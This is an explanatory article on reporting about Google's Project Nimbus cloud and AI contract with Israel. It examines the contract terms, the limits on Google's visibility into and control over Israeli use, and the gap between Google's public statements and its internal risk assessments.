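# The Intercept's reporting on internal Google documents about the risks of Project Nimbus

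## Project Nimbus and the sources of the reporting

Project Nimbus is a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) services to the Israeli state, including its armed forces. Israel's Finance Ministry awarded it in April 2021 and put its value at $1.2 billion. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from documents that journalists obtained. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, has given the fullest account of Google's own thinking. In internal papers from around the time of the bid, Google's staff and advisers wrote that the company would see little of what Israel did with the services and could do little to restrict it. They also expected the deal to put Google's reputation at risk.

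### What a cloud provider sells, and what it can see

A cloud provider rents out the computers in its data centres. Instead of buying servers, a customer uploads its data, runs its programs on the provider's machines and pays for what it uses. The industry calls any such program or body of data a workload. When Amazon (2021) announced its Israeli data centres, it said it offered more than 200 services, including storage, computing power, databases and machine learning.

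A cloud provider's billing records show how many machines a customer ran, for how long, how much data they held and which services the customer used, but not what the work was for. A database of vaccinations and a database of faces can produce the same charges. Providers also promise customers privacy and let them encrypt their data, since few banks or hospitals would move their records to the cloud otherwise. The limits on what a provider can see are therefore partly technical and partly contractual. It could in principle inspect more than it does, but the contract determines whether it may.

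A lot depends on which AI tool the customer picks. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) gives the clearest description of the tools in Nimbus. Cloud Vision is an image-analysis service that uses a model Google has already trained. The customer sends a picture and gets back labels for what is in it. Because Google built the model, it decides what the model will do. It let Vision detect that a picture contains a face but left out facial recognition, which would identify the person.

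AutoML lets a customer use its own data to train a custom model on Google's computers for its own purpose, so the limit that Google put on Vision does not apply. The customer can then download the model and run it "at the edge", for example on a traffic camera or a phone, with no connection to the cloud, so Google has no record of how the model is used.

An anonymous Google employee told The Intercept in 2022 that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". This is one person's account about cloud customers in general, but it fits how the products work.

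Google cannot see how its services are used, so it relies on rules set out in two documents. The Terms of Service are Google Cloud's standard contract with its customers, and the Acceptable Use Policy lists prohibited uses. The version of the policy in force when Google cited it to reporters in 2024 (Google, 2023) forbids customers to violate the legal rights of others, engage in illegal activity, or use the services for any "unlawful, invasive" purpose. Google's current text keeps those prohibitions alongside bans on viruses and spam, and says that a breach may lead to suspension or termination of the service. Judging by the dates Google gives for past versions, the December 2015 text was in force when Israel awarded the contract.

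One clause of the policy mentions violence that can cause death or serious harm, but only as an example of illegal activity. The policy does not ban violence as such, and a military that considers its operations lawful could accept it without much difficulty. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*, from December 2024, quotes only the end of the clause, which makes the ban look wider than it is.

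### The contract

Israel's Finance Ministry announced the winners of the Project Nimbus tender on 21 April 2021. As Orbach reported in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (2021), Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, won the cloud computing project for the country's public sector and military over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM.

The often-repeated figure of $1.2 billion is probably best taken as an estimate of the project's scale, not a fixed fee for the two companies to divide, because the sources use similar figures for different things. Solomon's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* gave it as the value of the tender, the government's competitive invitation to bid, which was 4 billion shekels. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* gave the same 4 billion shekels as the cost of building the cloud sites. Google forecast that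 it alone would receive $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years, according to a New York Times article syndicated in Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

Israel and the two companies had signed the contract by 24 May 2021. It runs for at least seven years and can be extended to 23, Teitelbaum wrote in *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs* (2021). The companies agreed to open data centres in Israel within two years. Having the centres in Israel was a central demand of the tender, because it keeps the state's data within the country's borders and under Israeli law. Until they were ready, the companies would serve the government from the Netherlands, Germany and Ireland. The companies also committed to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract.

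Google and Amazon hold one part of a larger programme. The consultancy KPMG won a separate tender to help plan the government's move to the cloud, and the ministry sought dozens of local firms to carry it out. Ministries can also buy other companies' software through a "digital marketplace" and run it on Google's and Amazon's clouds.

Google's announcement focused on civilian uses. *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021) mentioned healthcare, transportation and education, and described an agreement open to ministries, authorities and government-owned companies. Daniels, then Google Cloud's vice president for the public sector, did not mention the armed forces. The Israeli government was more open about military use. The Finance Ministry's announcement named "the defense establishment" as a user, and the Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists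 the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the bodies that have worked on the project, which began in early 2019. Soon after the award, Data Center Dynamics reported that customers would include the IDF and the Israel Land Authority, a state agency whose work includes allocating land in the occupied West Bank.

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also appears in Google's internal documents, under the name Israeli Security Agency. According to Deccan Herald's reprint, Google expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government.

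### Two earlier reports

Before any of Google's internal risk papers came out, the Intercept reporter Sam Biddle had written two articles about Nimbus from other material. The first appeared on 24 July 2022, when most people at Google still did not know what the system could do. Biddle based it on training documents and videos from an educational portal for Nimbus users, which anyone with the address could open. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, had found the address in Israeli contracting papers.

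The training material covered the full range of machine-learning tools in Google Cloud, including face detection, automatic image sorting, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which supposedly detects emotion in pictures, speech and writing. It also referred to courses for particular agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example. Some demonstrations were unimpressive. When the software was given an image of the huge grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, a Sydney amusement park, it rated every emotion on its list as very unlikely. It labeled the image a place of worship with 83% confidence and an amusement park with 64% confidence.

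In a recorded webinar, an audience member asked whether Nimbus could determine if a person was lying. The Google engineer who was presenting answered that in principle it could, and a colleague explained that a customer with enough voice recordings could use Google's infrastructure to train such a model. Researchers widely regard automated lie detection as junk science, and critics of the deal focused on that. The exchange also illustrates the problem with AutoML, which is that the customer chooses what the model is for. In this case, Google's representatives explained how a customer could build a model for a dubious purpose.

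The 2022 material is solid evidence of what Google offered, but it doesn't show how Israel used those services. The Intercept noted that most of the documents were standard teaching material that Google gives to cloud customers elsewhere.

The Intercept published the second article, *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*, on 1 May 2024. It is based on a 63-page Israeli procurement document in Hebrew, which the government first published in 2021 and last updated in October 2023. An appendix lists the bodies that must use Nimbus. They include Israel's central bank, its airports authority and the Settlement Division, a semi-official body that works to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The appendix also lists two state-owned arms makers: Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, whose products include the Spike missile, and Israel Aerospace Industries,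 which makes the Heron drone.

The listed bodies do not have to buy cloud services, but if they do, they must buy them from Google or Amazon or ask two government committees for an exemption. The document does not specify which services the arms makers would take, or from which company, though Rafael had announced in June 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. The article therefore establishes that the purchasing rule covers weapons manufacturers, which is hard to reconcile with Google's claim that Nimbus has nothing to do with weapons. It does not show that any particular weapons program runs on Google's machines. A year later, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* reported that Google does sell cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus.

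The contract had divided Google's workforce before the May 2024 article. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired about 50 people over the protests.

### The documents and their dates

Most of the argument about what Google knew and what it agreed to is based on five sets of documents. They came out through different newsrooms over eighteen months, and not in the order they were written. The Guardian obtained the last set and reported on it with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (2025) reproduces the +972 article.

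| Documents | Who wrote them | Who reported them, and when | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's email, 10 December 2020 | Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, to company executives | The Intercept, December 2024 | Journalists' excerpts only |
| The January 2021 assessment | Google's lawyers and policy staff, with outside consultants | The New York Times, in part, 3 December 2024; The Intercept, more fully, 12 May 2025 | Journalists' excerpts only |
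| The post-award report, written after Google won in April 2021 | Google staff, unnamed | The Intercept, 12 May 2025 | Journalists' excerpts only |
| Israeli contract papers, 2021, with updates to October 2023 | Israeli government procurement officials | The Intercept, 1 May 2024; The Intercept, December 2024 | The 63-page overview, in Hebrew, on the government's contracting portal; the amended terms of service remain confidential |
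| Finance Ministry papers, including a finalized version of the contract | Israel's Finance Ministry | The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, 29 October 2025 | Journalists' excerpts only |

Outsiders can check only the Israeli contract papers against originals, and the most important piece of those is missing. Both of The Intercept's 2024 articles describe a 63-page government document, very probably the same one. For everything else, readers depend on what reporters chose to quote.

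Some evidence supports trusting the excerpts. The New York Times and The Intercept quote the same sentence from the January 2021 assessment, about the risk of a link to human rights violations in the West Bank. The Intercept also showed parts of the assessment to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague. Google replied to both outlets with general statements about the contract and did not call the documents false.

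The two internal reports are less clearly separated than the table suggests. The New York Times referred to "documents" in the plural, and in December 2024 it quoted a phrase about having to breach international legal orders that The Intercept later attributed to the post-award report. The Times reporters may well have seen both reports.

Other leaks relate to Nimbus less directly. Washington Examiner's *Google sold AI technology to IDF following Gaza war outbreak* reports that The Washington Post obtained documents in which a Google cloud employee pressed for the Ministry of Defense to get more access to the company's AI in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The most recent disclosure concerns Amazon. On 17 November 2026, Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* summarised documents uncovered by The Guardian, according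 to which the Israeli military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition.

The Intercept's December 2024 article covered the terms of the contract. That same week, The New York Times reported that consultants at Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the human rights consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, worried that Google would understand little of how its Israeli customers used the technology. Google's own written acknowledgement that it could not fully oversee Israel's use did not become public until The Intercept reported it on 12 May 2025, more than four years after the January 2021 assessment.

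## The contract terms reported in December 2024 and Google's public account

For most of 2024, Google answered questions about Nimbus with the same two-sentence statement. Google said the contract covered work that Israeli ministries ran on its commercial cloud, and that those ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". It also said the work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence services. Google emailed the statement to The Verge in April, according to an excerpt on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. A spokesperson gave it to The Intercept for its May article on the arms makers, and added that Google would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance. The statement also appeared in Wired in July and in TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company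 to Drop Military Contracts* in August.

On 2 December 2024, The Intercept compared Google's statement with Israeli contract documents and an email from a Google lawyer. The documents contradict what Google said about its Terms of Service. They do not contradict the phrase "not directed at", but that phrase commits Google to much less than it seems to.

### The Adjusted Terms of Service

The main evidence is the 63-page overview of the contract on Israel's public contracting portal. According to the overview, "the tenderer" adjusted the winning suppliers' service agreement for each service they provide under Nimbus, and the "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply" to what the government uses on the winners' clouds. A tenderer is usually the bidder, but The Intercept takes the word to mean Israel, which must be right because the sentence distinguishes the tenderer from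 the suppliers. Elsewhere, the article says Google and Israel drafted the adjusted terms together, but according to the quoted wording, Israel made the changes.

If the Adjusted Terms are the only ones, Google's standard contract is not in force, and Google was wrong to tell reporters that ministries had agreed to it. In its statements to Wired and TIME, Google linked the names of both documents to the public copies on its website, so anyone who followed the links would have concluded that the published text bound Israel.

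Google's own terms make that unlikely. The public terms of August 2020, the year before the award, took effect when a customer clicked to accept them (Google, 2020), whereas Israel signed a contract after a tender. Under the version of 13 October 2025, the published terms do not apply to customers who signed an offline variant of the agreement (Google, 2025). Governments and big companies often sign separate contracts, and there is nothing improper in this, but it makes the public terms a poor guide to what any large customer has accepted.

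In its guide to the agreement, Google explains that acceptable use policies belong to the "URL Terms", extra documents that the Terms of Service incorporate by reference. The Acceptable Use Policy therefore binds a customer through the Terms of Service. Once Israel replaced those terms, the policy could apply only if the Adjusted Terms, or some other part of the Nimbus contract, incorporated it. Even under the standard contract, the customer's order form prevails over the policy where the two conflict.

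The Intercept attributes the bans on violating people's legal rights and on "invasive" uses to the Terms of Service, but they are in the Acceptable Use Policy. The distinction matters because the Terms of Service contain the firmer rule on weapons. In the October 2025 text, Google forbids customers to use its cloud for "High-Risk Activities", where the use or failure of the service could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Its examples include weaponry, nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support. A separate clause rules out anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for military goods. Google also reserves the right to investigate suspected breaches of the Acceptable Use Policy, including by reviewing the customer's applications and data.

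The clause on high-risk activities seems intended to protect Google from liability when a server fails, and was probably not written with human rights in mind. It would still apply to a missile maker that ran a weapon's software on Google's machines. The wording in force when Israel signed may have differed from the 2025 text, but Google has kept the rule since. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an October 2026 revision that extends it to AI agents.

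The Acceptable Use Policy has nothing as strong. Google's change log lists a revision concerning terrorism and child exploitation in February 2023, nearly two years after the Nimbus award. In June 2026 Google merged the rules for Google Maps Platform, its mapping service for developers, into the policy. Those rules added the current policy's only clause on weapons, which covers only Maps customers and applies only where the use of the weapon would probably be illegal.

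The document that Israel replaced mattered more for weapons than the Acceptable Use Policy did. Even if Google is right that Israel accepted that policy, the replacement may have removed a ban on weapons work from the contract.

### What "not directed at" leaves open

In its second sentence, Google describes the contract's purpose when it says the contract is "not directed at" military workloads. That description could be true even if the contract did not prohibit such workloads, and it leaves open whether Google would object if the customer ran them.

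The Israeli papers permit broad use of the services. According to the overview, the government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. The Intercept also quotes a separate paper on the Digital Marketplace, which offers other companies' software. That paper allows agencies to move any type of system or information to the service, "including vital systems of high sensitivity level", and rules out every restriction on services in the marketplace, "including 'permitted use' rules".

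In May 2024, The Intercept described a spreadsheet of the marketplace's offerings that included Foundry, a data-analysis tool from the American defence and intelligence contractor Palantir. Palantir markets Foundry mainly as civilian software, though US Special Operations Command and Britain's Royal Navy also use it.

The sentence about "permitted use" concerns the marketplace, so it cannot by itself show that Google gave up its rules for its own products, such as AutoML. The overview's clause does cover Google's own catalogue, but it could be mainly a promise of access, barring Google from withholding from Israel a product that it sells to others, while the Adjusted Terms still govern conduct. The marketplace paper also ties use to the government's "function and purpose as a public service" for the state and its citizens, but this is a weak limit because defence is among the functions of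 a state.

Part of Google's sentence is probably accurate. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that, according to Google's internal papers, Nimbus would cover unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while classified work would go through a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its role in Natrolite. If the plan held, Nimbus does exclude classified workloads. The rest of the sentence is harder to defend, because unclassified work for a defence ministry is still military work and Shin Bet is an intelligence service.

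The wording of Google's denial has also changed. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted an earlier version, which said Nimbus was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Jeanette Patell of Google used that version before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. That wording does not cover routine, unclassified military work, because the adjectives limit "military workloads". In the version reporters received from April 2024, an extra comma and a moved "or" make "military workloads" a separate item. This broadened the denial, although nothing in the known contract had changed. A press officer may have made the edit only for style.

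Google's representatives also tended to emphasize the customer's civilian side. Patell said she was not personally familiar with the contract, then repeated the company's public description of it as work for ministries "such as finance, health care, transportation and education", according to the openparliament.ca transcript. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Nimbus was a request for proposals from Israel's Ministry of Finance, KQED reported. The Finance Ministry did run the tender, but it was buying for the whole government, including the defence establishment.

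Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that asked its leaders to end military customers' access to DeepMind's technology. They made up about 5% of the laboratory. They wrote that Google's statement "does not deny the allegations" that its technology enables violence, or surveillance that breaks international norms. One signatory told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied with the same assurance that Google gave the press, that Google Cloud's customers had a legal duty to follow the Terms of Service and the Acceptable Use Policy.

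### The lawyer's email

Google's executives had received a different description of the contract before the company bid. On 10 December 2020, Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, wrote to them that Google Cloud was preparing an offer for Nimbus, known inside the company as "Selenite". Google Cloud believed Nimbus was the largest government purchase of public cloud in the world. Du Boulay warned that if Google won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

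He went on to warn that Israel would have a "unilateral right to impose contract changes" and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over what The Intercept quotes as "permitted uses … breaches". He did not explain in the email what would stop Google from suing.

The first of these warnings is unremarkable, because fixed conditions are common in public tenders, where every bidder has to price the same contract. The right to change the contract is more unusual, at least for Google. Its standard terms give that right to Google, which may update the agreement by posting a new version. Most material changes take effect after 30 days, and a customer who objects can leave. By du Boulay's account, Israel would hold the right to change the Nimbus contract. Israel might therefore have since removed a prohibition that was still in the Adjusted Terms in 2021, and Google would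 have had little say.

The passage about suing helps Google in one respect, because a customer can breach rules on permitted use only if the contract has such rules. Du Boulay therefore seems to have expected the Nimbus contract to place some limits on what Israel could do, even if Google could not recover money if Israel broke them. This inference relies on only a few words, and The Intercept cut something from the middle of the phrase. The email also predates the award, so it describes the contract on offer, which may differ from the one Israel and Google signed.

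### How much of Google's rules may survive

Because the Adjusted Terms are secret, outsiders cannot compare them with the standard terms. The adjustments might change only the governing law and currency, or they might remove the rule on high-risk activities while keeping others, such as the ban on spam. The Intercept acknowledges that it is unclear how the two sets of terms differ, but the article's headline does not reflect that uncertainty.

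There is some evidence that Israel accepted the Acceptable Use Policy. In its account of the post-award report, The Intercept refers to the time "before the government agreed to abide by" the policy, which implies that it later did. The words are the reporter's, not a quotation from the contract, but they are consistent with du Boulay's phrase about permitted uses and with what Google has said all along about the policy. Google's staff privately regarded the policy as a rule about harmful content more than human rights.

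Other evidence suggests that the terms differ greatly from the standard ones. In October 2025, The Guardian reported on leaked Finance Ministry papers and described "stringent and unorthodox" controls that both companies had agreed to in the 2021 deal, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sadaf Doost, a lawyer at the Abolitionist Law Center in Pennsylvania, told The Intercept that the contract lets Israeli officials modify the companies' standard terms in ways the public cannot see.

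On this evidence, Israel most likely accepted some form of the Acceptable Use Policy in a contract whose other terms it wrote itself and may be able to rewrite. Google would then be right about the policy but wrong to cite "our Terms of Service" with a link to the public version. How far the policy restricts Israel, which is also allowed to make "any use" of the catalogue, depends on which clause prevails and whether Google is allowed to suspend the service at all.

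### Google's replies

On 30 October 2024, a month before the report came out, an employee at a staff question session asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company was keeping its Nimbus work consistent with its AI Principles. These public commitments ruled out weapons and some surveillance at the time. Walker said that the contract was aimed at Google's public cloud work, not at classified military information, and that "everything that's on our Cloud network, our public Cloud," came under the Acceptable Use Policy and the Terms of Service. "I can assure you that we take all this seriously," he told staff, according to a transcript that The Intercept obtained.

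The employee had asked about Google's promises regarding its own conduct, but Walker answered with rules for customers. Israel had replaced one of the two documents he named. Du Boulay had warned executives about the terms by email almost four years earlier, though nothing in the public record shows that Walker knew of the email.

The Intercept reported that in February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. This removed the basis for the promise its spokesperson had added in May 2024. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had a new deal with the Pentagon, and DeepMind's British staff had begun a drive to form a union in response.

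When The Intercept asked Google about the contract language, spokesperson Atle Erlingsson replied that the company had been very clear about Nimbus and about "the Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it". He ended with "Nothing has changed" and would not discuss the Adjusted Terms. In the summer, Google had written of "our" Terms of Service and linked to them. Erlingsson instead wrote of "the" terms "that govern it", which could just as well mean the Adjusted Terms. If so, his statement is true but uninformative. It is unclear whether he meant it that way. Another spokesperson, Denise Duffy-Parkes, sent The Intercept the same reply word for word in May 2025 in answer to a list of detailed questions.

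A spokesperson for Israel's Finance Ministry declined to release the Adjusted Terms because they were "confidential", a reply that The Intercept added to its article on 10 December 2024. The refusal confirms from the customer's side that a separate set of terms exists, which Google has never said publicly.

Google could clear up much of this by listing which of its prohibitions Israel accepted, without publishing the contract. Outside groups have pressed it for such details, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, which wrote to Google's head of human rights, Alexandra Walden, on 27 September 2024, two months before the documents came out. EFF's *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024) asked how the company had vetted the deal. In April 2026 EFF reported that Google had repeatedly promised to answer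 its questions, had taken no meaningful action, and had declined to publicly resolve the contradictions over the contract. Google's website still has the standard terms and a dated log of every recent change to them, but apparently no account of the terms that Israel accepted.

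## Google's internal assessments of what it could see and restrict

Google has never publicly said which terms Israel accepted, but its staff described their understanding of those terms in the January 2021 assessment and the post-award report. The Intercept usually identifies which document it is quoting. The New York Times did not, so a detail that appears only in Deccan Herald's reprint of the Times article could come from either document.

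### What Google could see

In the January 2021 assessment, Google's staff wrote that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. The Intercept quotes only those three words from the sentence and attributes the limit to the contract's wording. But some of the limit would apply to any cloud customer. In its standard terms of November 2019, Google promised not to access a customer's data except as necessary to provide the service and technical support. The terms let Google review customers' applications and data but did not require it to, and its procedure for handling a breach began only if Google "becomes aware" of one.

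Google seldom looks at what ordinary customers do, but it may look if it has a reason to. Its staff probably meant that it would lose much of that option with Israel, since otherwise their warning would apply to nearly every cloud contract Google signs. The clause that would settle this is not public.

Google's staff sometimes learn what a customer is doing when the customer asks for help. In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support how to make Gemini, Google's main AI model, more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The exchange is in documents that a former Google employee included in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). Support staff made suggestions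 and ran internal tests, and the former employee alleges that this breached Google's AI principles.

Google replied that it had given standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for "any meaningful usage". But The Washington Post noted that Google charges 15 cents a minute for tracking objects in a separate video service. At that price, $200 pays for about 22 hours of footage. Although it is unclear whether the account belonged to Nimbus, the episode suggests what limited visibility might mean in practice, because Google's staff knew the purpose of the work only from the customer's description in a support request.

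### What Google could refuse

Google's staff wrote in the January 2021 assessment that Google was "not permitted to restrict the types of services and information" that the government chose to move to the cloud. They named the Ministry of Defense and the Shin Bet among the bodies this covered. On that reading, Google could not host the ministry's payroll but refuse to host its surveillance footage, or sell it storage but refuse to sell it image analysis.

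That rule governs what Israel may bring to the cloud. The staff wrote that attempts to prevent damaging uses once it is there "may be constrained by the terms of the tender". Customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer", an exception that left Google some room to object to illegal use. The Intercept's article opens by reporting that Google "knew it couldn't control" what Israel would do, which is firmer than the staff's "may be constrained".

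The phrase "applicable law" gives Google little room to restrict Israel's use of Nimbus, however. The law that applies to an Israeli ministry is primarily Israeli law, and Google's staff noted later in the assessment that Nimbus would fall under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction. A lawyer could argue that "applicable law" includes treaties that bind Israel, such as the Geneva Conventions, but Google would have to make that argument under Israeli jurisdiction. If Israeli law permitted a form of surveillance that foreign courts condemned, Google would probably have no basis for objecting. The Israeli contract overview supports this reading, since it allows the government to "make any use of any service". Because that text comes from the customer, it is good evidence that Google's staff had read the tender correctly.

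### Foreign requests for data

Google also had to plan for foreign investigators who might want data that Israel stored on Google's machines. According to The Intercept, the company must tell Israel as early as possible about foreign legal scrutiny and must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". The Intercept does not say which report the phrase comes from, but quotes it in the middle of its account of the January 2021 assessment.

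In the post-award report, Google's staff wrote that the company had to set up "bespoke and strict processes" to protect sensitive government data. They also wrote that Google could not answer law enforcement requests without consulting Israel and, in some cases, getting its approval, which "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law". Google described such risks as "onerous", according to Deccan Herald's reprint.

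Part of this is normal for a cloud company. Under its 2019 terms, Google would try to notify a customer before disclosing confidential information under a legal order, and would try to comply with reasonable requests about opposing the disclosure. But it could skip both steps if they might violate the order, obstruct a government investigation, or lead to death or serious physical harm. The published excerpts about Nimbus contain no such exception, and Google sometimes needs Israel's approval before it can respond to an order. A European prosecutor with a valid warrant for Nimbus data could therefore force Google to break either its contract or the law.

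No such case has come to light. When The Guardian reported on related Israeli demands in October 2025, Google declined to say which of them it had accepted. The company said it was "false" to imply that it had taken part in illegal activity, according to an excerpt on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Google's denial is consistent with its staff's warning, because a promise to resist foreign orders may not break any law until Google defies one.

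### The Classified Team and Natrolite

In both reports, Google's staff described a Classified Team within the company, made up of Israeli nationals with security clearances. Its purpose was to "receive information by [Israel] that cannot be shared with [Google]". According to the January 2021 assessment, the team would train with government security agencies and take part in "joint drills and scenarios tailored to specific threats". The staff noted that Google Cloud had no comparable arrangement with any other country at the time.

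The Intercept treats the team as evidence of deep collaboration with Israel's security agencies. The mention of drills and threats also allows a narrower reading, in which the team exists mainly to defend the data centres against attack. Israel would have to share intelligence with someone at Google for that purpose.

 

Whatever its purpose, the team makes it harder to say what Google knows about the customer. Some employees could learn things they are not allowed to tell their managers, who could then truthfully deny knowing them.

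Despite its name, the Classified Team belongs to Nimbus, not to Natrolite, the separate contract for classified workloads. The Intercept found the plan for Natrolite in one of the two reports but does not specify which, or give the contract's value, date or supplier. Selenite, Google's code name for Nimbus, and natrolite are both minerals, which suggests that Google chose both names. That would not show that Google won the Natrolite contract or even bid for it, and Google has not explained its role.

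### Reputation and revenue

The Intercept reported that du Boulay told executives in his December 2020 email that Nimbus carried risks and rewards "which are significant if we win". Google's staff and consultants addressed both in the January 2021 assessment. They wrote that because the contract included "sensitive customers" such as the Ministry of Defense, Google's services "could be used for, or linked to" human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and they named "reputation harm" as the consequence for Google.

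A company's risk report is about risks to the company, but The Intercept reports that the staff also saw an urgent need to reduce the danger to Palestinians' rights. They recommended that Google, if it went ahead, "secure additional assurances" against such uses. They also noted that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract and accept these risks before the company submitted its proposal. Google did not make Kurian available for comment.

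The assessment is strong evidence of what Google's staff foresaw. It cannot show that Israel abused the service, because the service did not exist in January 2021. Gaby Portnoy, who ran Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that thanks to the Nimbus cloud "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting". He declined to elaborate, according to The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*. His remark is evidence that the military used Nimbus, but it does not identify Google's share of the work or any unlawful act.

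The Intercept reported that Google expected up to $3.3 billion in revenue between 2023 and 2027, while the New York Times, as reprinted in Deccan Herald, reported a forecast of $1.26 billion over seven years. The most likely explanation is that the forecasts differ in scope. The larger one was for a purpose-built data centre in Israel and included sales to the financial sector and to companies such as the drug maker Teva. The smaller one seems to cover the Nimbus contract itself, including sales to local governments and some health care providers. This is an inference, since neither outlet explains the gap, and Google may have made the forecasts at different times. If the inference is right, Google expected to earn most of its Israeli revenue from customers outside the contract.

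Google expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense, about 42% of the smaller forecast and two and a half times the $208 million it expected from the rest of the central government. Yet its public examples of Nimbus customers were all civilian ministries. Google's actual receipts are unknown.

The money was small for Google, averaging $180 million a year against sales of $258 billion in 2021. It mattered more to the cloud division, which was struggling to compete with Amazon and Microsoft. Roberto González, a San José State University professor who studies tech companies' military business, told the Times that the deal showed military and intelligence customers that Google was "open for business". In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a $9 billion cloud contract.

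### What became of BSR's advice

Before the deal, BSR advised Google to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military, carry out due diligence on how customers used the services, and write its AI principles into the contract.

Google did not follow the advice on AI. According to Deccan Herald's reprint, it had kept AI tools from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel. It may not have had the choice, if the tender really barred it from restricting the types of services the military used. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, the Ministry of Defense requested Vertex, a service for applying AI to a customer's own data, and one employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. In November 2024, an employee requested access to Gemini for the IDF, which wanted to build an assistant to process documents and audio. Such an assistant might sort office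 paperwork or intercepted calls. The Washington Post, which obtained the internal documents, could not establish from them how the military used the tools.

BSR's consultants recommended due diligence to ensure that Israel used Google's services as intended, because Google had little visibility into its customers' work. But Google could hardly make such checks without that visibility, which its own staff expected it to lack. Whether it attempted any checks after signing is unknown. In the summer of 2024, more than 100 employees asked managers and the human rights team to review the company's work with the Israeli military, and one employee told The Washington Post that the requests went unanswered.

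EFF argues that a provider should investigate early because it can see little of what its customers do, and calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". It concedes that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for all the companies involved. Its argument is stronger for Google than for most suppliers because, before the company bid, Google's staff had identified both the danger of misuse and the difficulty of detecting it.

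BSR's remaining proposal was to add Google's AI principles to the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance, or to harm people, even where Israeli law allowed it. Israel did not add them. It did say that Google could suspend customers who violated the Terms of Service and the Acceptable Use Policy, according to Deccan Herald's reprint. That may be the closest Israel came to giving the "additional assurances" that Google's staff had wanted, though The Intercept found it unclear whether Israel ever offered any. The right to suspend customers is also less useful if Google cannot see their violations.

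### The Acceptable Use Policy

In the post-award report, Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the Acceptable Use Policy, reasoning that "the Israel government should not be posting harmful content itself". The Intercept takes this as a sign that Google designed the policy to block things like sexual imagery and computer viruses.

The staff's estimate was reasonable as a prediction about harmful content. But the danger described in the January 2021 assessment was that Israel might use the cloud to violate people's rights. An agency can do that without posting anything, for example by storing intercepted calls or searching a collection of photographs for a face. Most of the general prohibitions in Google's current policy concern spam, malicious software, fraud and interference with Google's own systems.

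The clauses on illegal activity and "the legal rights of others" could in principle cover surveillance or violence, but Israeli law would largely determine what counts as illegal. The Terms of Service that Israel replaced had a firmer rule, against weaponry and other high-risk activities. Google's November 2019 text allowed it to suspend a customer immediately for breaking that rule, while a breach of the Acceptable Use Policy required 24 hours' notice.

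### Google's replies

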